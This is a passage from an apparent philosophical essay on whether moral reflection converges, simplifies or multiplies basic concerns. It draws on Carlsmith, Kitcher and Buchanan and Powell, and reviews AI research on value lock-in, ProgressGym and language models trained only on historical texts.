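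Both hypotheses predict that inventions will lead to new derived concerns, so finding such concerns should hardly favor either one. For example, a Victorian mother who objected to forged letters would need no new basic concern to condemn software that imitates her son's voice and asks her for money.

Technology can also reveal that someone who seemed to have one concern had two. A person who values only pleasure and a person who values only getting what people want now agree about most practical matters, since both want everybody to be healthy. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these two people will disagree more as technology improves. The first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have few desires left, and the second might think such a life nearly worthless.

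Most of us have never had to choose between these lives. Someone who refused a machine's offer of permanent bliss might seem to have acquired a new concern, when she had held it all along and it had never been tested. Or she may have had no settled view until she faced the choice, and formed one by making it. A historian who recorded only her refusal could not tell which of these had happened.

### Three forecasts

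One forecast is that reflection will bring nearly everyone to the same small core of concerns. If so, societies that argue separately should arrive at similar short lists, and people who keep arguing about a topic should have fewer and fewer independent reasons. People should often drop concerns, as G. E. Moore did when he stopped thinking that a beautiful world nobody sees could be good in itself, and they should rarely take them up again. A concern would count against this forecast if well-informed people with nothing to gain kept it through long criticism and nobody could derive it from their other concerns. The objection to the man with the telescope may be such a concern.

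*Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, an online essay, makes an optimistic case for convergence. It argues that discovering facts, including facts about consciousness and about how to compare one being's experiences with another's, could eventually remove almost all moral disagreement. It also predicts that consistency will remove some other disagreements. For example, many people would rather give money to one person they can identify than to a larger group of people they can't identify. Suppose Alice could instead give the same amount to a group that includes that person, without knowing which member it is. Surely she would prefer to help the whole group, which makes it hard to see why identification should matter so much.

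But the essay admits that no fact seems to bear on some claims, including the claims that only experiences can be good or bad and that everyone's experiences matter equally. These two claims are central to the dispute between simplification and elaboration. Someone who rejects the first can value a forest or a promise for its own sake. Rejecting the second allows a parent to give her own child extra weight. People could therefore agree on every fact the essay mentions and still disagree about whether there is one basic concern or many.

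A second forecast is that the list of basic concerns keeps growing. If so, people in every period should give reasons that no earlier concern explains, and keep giving them after critics have offered to meet all their older concerns in some other way. Old concerns must also mostly survive, because a society that stops valuing chastity and starts valuing wilderness has changed its list without lengthening it. This forecast would be less plausible if supposedly new concerns kept turning out to be old ones, as privacy largely did, or if additions became rare while people went on arguing and learning.

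Finally, the result of reflection may depend on where people start. If so, societies with the same information and similar freedom to argue should remain different, and we should be able to trace the differences to their earlier traditions. The growing distance between countries' answers in the World Values Survey fits this prediction, but it may only reflect different speeds of change. Stronger evidence would come from countries that had debated a question openly for generations and whose views had stopped changing while still far apart. The prediction would be much less plausible if traditions with little contact kept reaching the same surprising conclusions.

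The values a society reaches through reflection could depend on its starting point whether reflection simplifies or elaborates them. For example, two societies might each simplify their values to two basic concerns without converging, because they have neither concern in common.

### Would reflective societies converge?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think broad convergence is unlikely even under good conditions. They give present agreement little weight because people have done so little moral reflection. Similarly, two walkers who leave the same spot and go ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. If each step is in a random direction, the typical distance between them after n steps is √(2n) steps, or about 14 steps after 100 and 141 after 10,000.

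Reflection differs from a random walk because a strong argument would pull people from different starting points in the same direction, as the demand for consistency seems to have done with slavery. Whether people would end up with the same values then depends on whether reflection leads to one stable set of values or several.

The essay argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anybody wants. If there are, reflective people might all discover them, but the facts may be so strange that few would want to act on them. If there are not, there is little reason to expect people to reach the same values. Even two people who became utilitarians and wanted only pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that no human has ever had.

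This sets a much higher standard than the simplification hypothesis requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether two people would agree closely enough to produce a future that both thought nearly perfect. Two people who share the same three basic concerns could fall far short of that if they weight them differently. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's example also shows that a person with one basic concern may not have simple values. If no short rule determines which experiences she would value most, the stranger's instructions must list them, and the entry under "pleasure" might be longer than a pluralist's whole list.

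People might also refuse to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. In another of the essay's examples, you are about to buy your partner a birthday present but suspect that, after countless years of thought, you would no longer see why your partner should come before anyone else. You might well buy the present anyway, in which case you are either failing to act on your idealized values or rejecting a form of reflection that leaves out something you care about.

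Advanced AI could in principle let a person simulate her own reflection billions of times, from different starting points and by different methods. This would come close to the ideal test, for which history is only a substitute. If every simulation ended with the same few concerns, that would very strongly support the simplification hypothesis. If they ended differently, she would have to decide which to trust.

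### Which idealized self?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be no correct way to make that decision. He imagines a version of himself who has all the relevant information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something the present Carlsmith has no concept for. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies would be a dreadful mistake. By assumption, he would agree if he went through the same process. But enough tampering with his brain could make him want almost anything, so he needs a way to tell processes that improve his judgment from those that only change it.

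Full information doesn't seem to be enough to determine a person's idealized values. The order in which someone reads two books might affect the values they end up with. And if someone wants two things that conflict, knowing more about the world may not determine which they should give up.

A person deciding how to idealize his values could rely on the kind of reflection he favours now, but he may be torn between several kinds, or favour one that he would regret. A man who trusts only his sect's scriptures may prefer a form of reflection that never exposes him to anything else. If we appeal to what he would choose if he were better informed, we are using an idealized version of him to choose how to idealize him. Requiring him to approve of the process afterwards doesn't help either, since a successfully brainwashed man usually approves of what happened to him.

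Carlsmith thinks nearly all the plausible versions of a person might agree that she should not torture cats, and that this agreement could guide her even if they disagreed about much else. But where they disagree, he thinks she may have to create her values by choosing, because there is nothing further to discover.

If he is right, the dispute over simplicity may have no single answer for some people. In the case of the sheriff who could save four more lives by framing the tramp, one woman might drop her objection because she thinks a simple theory is worth the loss of a few strong convictions, while another might keep it because she trusts the conviction more than the theory. Both may know all the facts and be consistent. We can learn from history how often people have chosen each way, but not how much weight simplicity deserves.

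### Progress without an endpoint

Moral progress may also have no final stage to predict. Buchanan and Powell argue that we should not define it as movement towards an ideal society. They borrow a dilemma from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal is close to the society we know, we can judge it fairly well, but it probably reflects our blind spots. If it is very different, such as a society in which everybody loves everybody equally, we know too little about what living there would be like. A vague ideal avoids both problems but gives no guidance.

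They illustrate how bad a blind spot can be with a letter that Tocqueville quotes, written by an aristocrat in France before the Revolution. Writing to her daughter, she comes across as a caring and thoughtful grandmother. Then she mentions that after a tax protest in the nearby village, the leader was broken on the wheel and others were hanged. She thinks the punishments set a good example, and her ideal France would probably have had villagers who were more respectful.

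Buchanan and Powell add that what people count as progress could change. Britain abolished slavery in its empire without a civil war, while the United States fought one that killed about 700,000 combatants. If peaceful reform became more common, people might reasonably stop calling a change progress unless it came about by decent means. This would add a condition that earlier reformers did not impose.

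They also see no good reason, at present, to think that all of morality follows from one principle. Some utilitarians and followers of Kant believe it does, but nobody has produced the derivation. Still, Buchanan and Powell allow that human limitations may make morality look less unified than it is. They describe their caution as a view about what we know, which is compatible with a fixed set of moral truths. Their argument therefore gives reason to distrust confident forecasts of any kind, including the forecast that our concerns will keep multiplying.

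In the draft chapter *Progressive Valuation*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher goes further and rejects the idea of a separate realm of values for people to discover. In his account, people make progress by overcoming deficiencies in how they judge and live. A change counts as progress if people have good grounds for it and would still have them after any further well-grounded changes. People learn from their past successes and failures which methods of judging work. They can then use those methods to keep revising their judgments indefinitely, including their judgments of what succeeded.

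We can call the abolition of slavery progress without knowing what a perfect society would value, just as a surgeon can tell that anaesthetics improved operations without having any idea of a perfect operation. But Kitcher's test still depends on later revisions, and a concern that remained justified through all of them would closely resemble an idealized value, even if nobody ever completed the list of such concerns. His account also leaves open whether that list would get longer, since people can overcome a deficiency by dropping a taboo as well as by noticing something they had neglected.

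### Teaching AI the history of morals

Some AI researchers have tried to learn from moral change directly. They worry about lock-in, where AI systems trained on present opinions reinforce those opinions in users and so preserve present mistakes. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for systems meant to avoid this. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train versions of Meta's language model Llama 3 to stand in for the people of each of nine centuries. They then scored each model on 19 dimensions of value, based on its answers to 5,104 questions.

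In one test, an AI system interacts with these stand-ins one century at a time and has to track their values as they change. In another, it has to predict the values of later centuries. In a third, the system also influences the stand-ins, as a chatbot might influence its users, and scores higher if their views end up closer to later opinion.

The results gave little support to the idea that moral change follows a simple trend. On the anticipation test, a system that merely adopted each century's values scored up to 31.7 out of 45, while the best forecasting system scored 31.3. With a different training method, forecasting did help. The simpler of the two forecasting methods came first on no test with either training method. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

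The models were also weak stand-ins for people of the past. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and the researchers used another modern model to clean the historical documents and put them into modern English. The process could easily have turned a medieval idea into a modern one. Nearly all the texts were in English, and Qiu and colleagues report that the models reflected historical trends only to a limited degree.

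A deeper problem for studying idealized values is that the design measures progress by closeness to what people later believed, so a society drifting at random would also appear to progress. And because the 19 dimensions are fixed, the scores cannot show anyone acquiring a concern outside them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that there is only one human history to learn from, and that their approach may amplify existing moral concepts without explaining how new ones arise. They suggest that AI systems capable of philosophical reasoning might do better.

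### Lock-in and agreement

Later work has studied lock-in with mathematical models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes people and an AI system that learn from one another. If N is the number of agents, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the degrees of trust between people and the AI, the critical point is:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

With 101 agents, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold. In simulations, the group's beliefs approached the truth at 0.9, just below the threshold, but settled on a false belief every time at 1.1. The model concerns beliefs about facts, but a similar process could produce moral agreement. If everyone consulted the same AI system and came to share its values, their agreement would count as one case rather than billions.

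*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models the speed of social change. Let E be the norms of a society's institutions and V the average of its members' values. The norms change at the rate:

dE/dt = v + κ(V − E)

Here v is the pace set by outside forces, and κ is how strongly institutions respond to people. If κ is zero, AI assistants that anchor users to their old values have no effect on institutions. As κ increases, the assistants slow institutions down too. The forward direction of change is an assumption of the model, so the model can show how AI might delay moral change but not whether the change would be an improvement.

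### Models that have read only old books

Other researchers have tried to build models that better represent the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a modern model shown examples of period prose did not imitate the style convincingly. Further training on old texts produced passages that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from real ones. The paper tentatively concludes that a model may have to be trained on period texts from the start.

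Several teams have built such models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on about 54 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from texts dating up to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918 and reports that another project has made models with various cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could ask models with different cutoff dates the same moral question to see when the answer changes, or compare Polish answers with English ones.

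Keeping later ideas out of Talkie is difficult. Some later material slipped into its training texts, so its answers can include facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used modern AI systems to train it to hold a conversation, and they expect that this influenced its behaviour. A moral opinion that looks ahead of its time may have come from either source.

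Even a model trained without any later text would have learned only from what people wrote and libraries kept. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, cautions that written records are a biased sample and that modelling texts may not be the same as modelling the minds behind them. For example, a model trained on Jamaican newspapers from 1780 would mostly reproduce the opinions of slave owners.

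*Time Machine Experiments* is similarly careful. Talking to talkie, rather than to a modern model, made participants less inclined to think people used to be more moral. This finding is about people today, and the researchers say explicitly that such conversations do not establish what people in the past believed.

These models can learn which arguments appeared in print, which concerns writers connected, and how published opinion changed. They may also help with the derivability test. If a model is given the facts about factory farms and its output condemns the farms for reasons already common in its training texts, that is some evidence that people needed no new basic concern to condemn them.

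Failure would be harder to interpret. When shown examples of computer programs, talkie can write only very simple ones, so it might fail to derive a norm about wetlands just because it reasons badly. Levine and colleagues trained a modern model with the same design on text from the web, which could help measure talkie's general ability. But the modern model has read modern arguments about wetlands, so its success would not show that anyone could have derived the norm in 1930.
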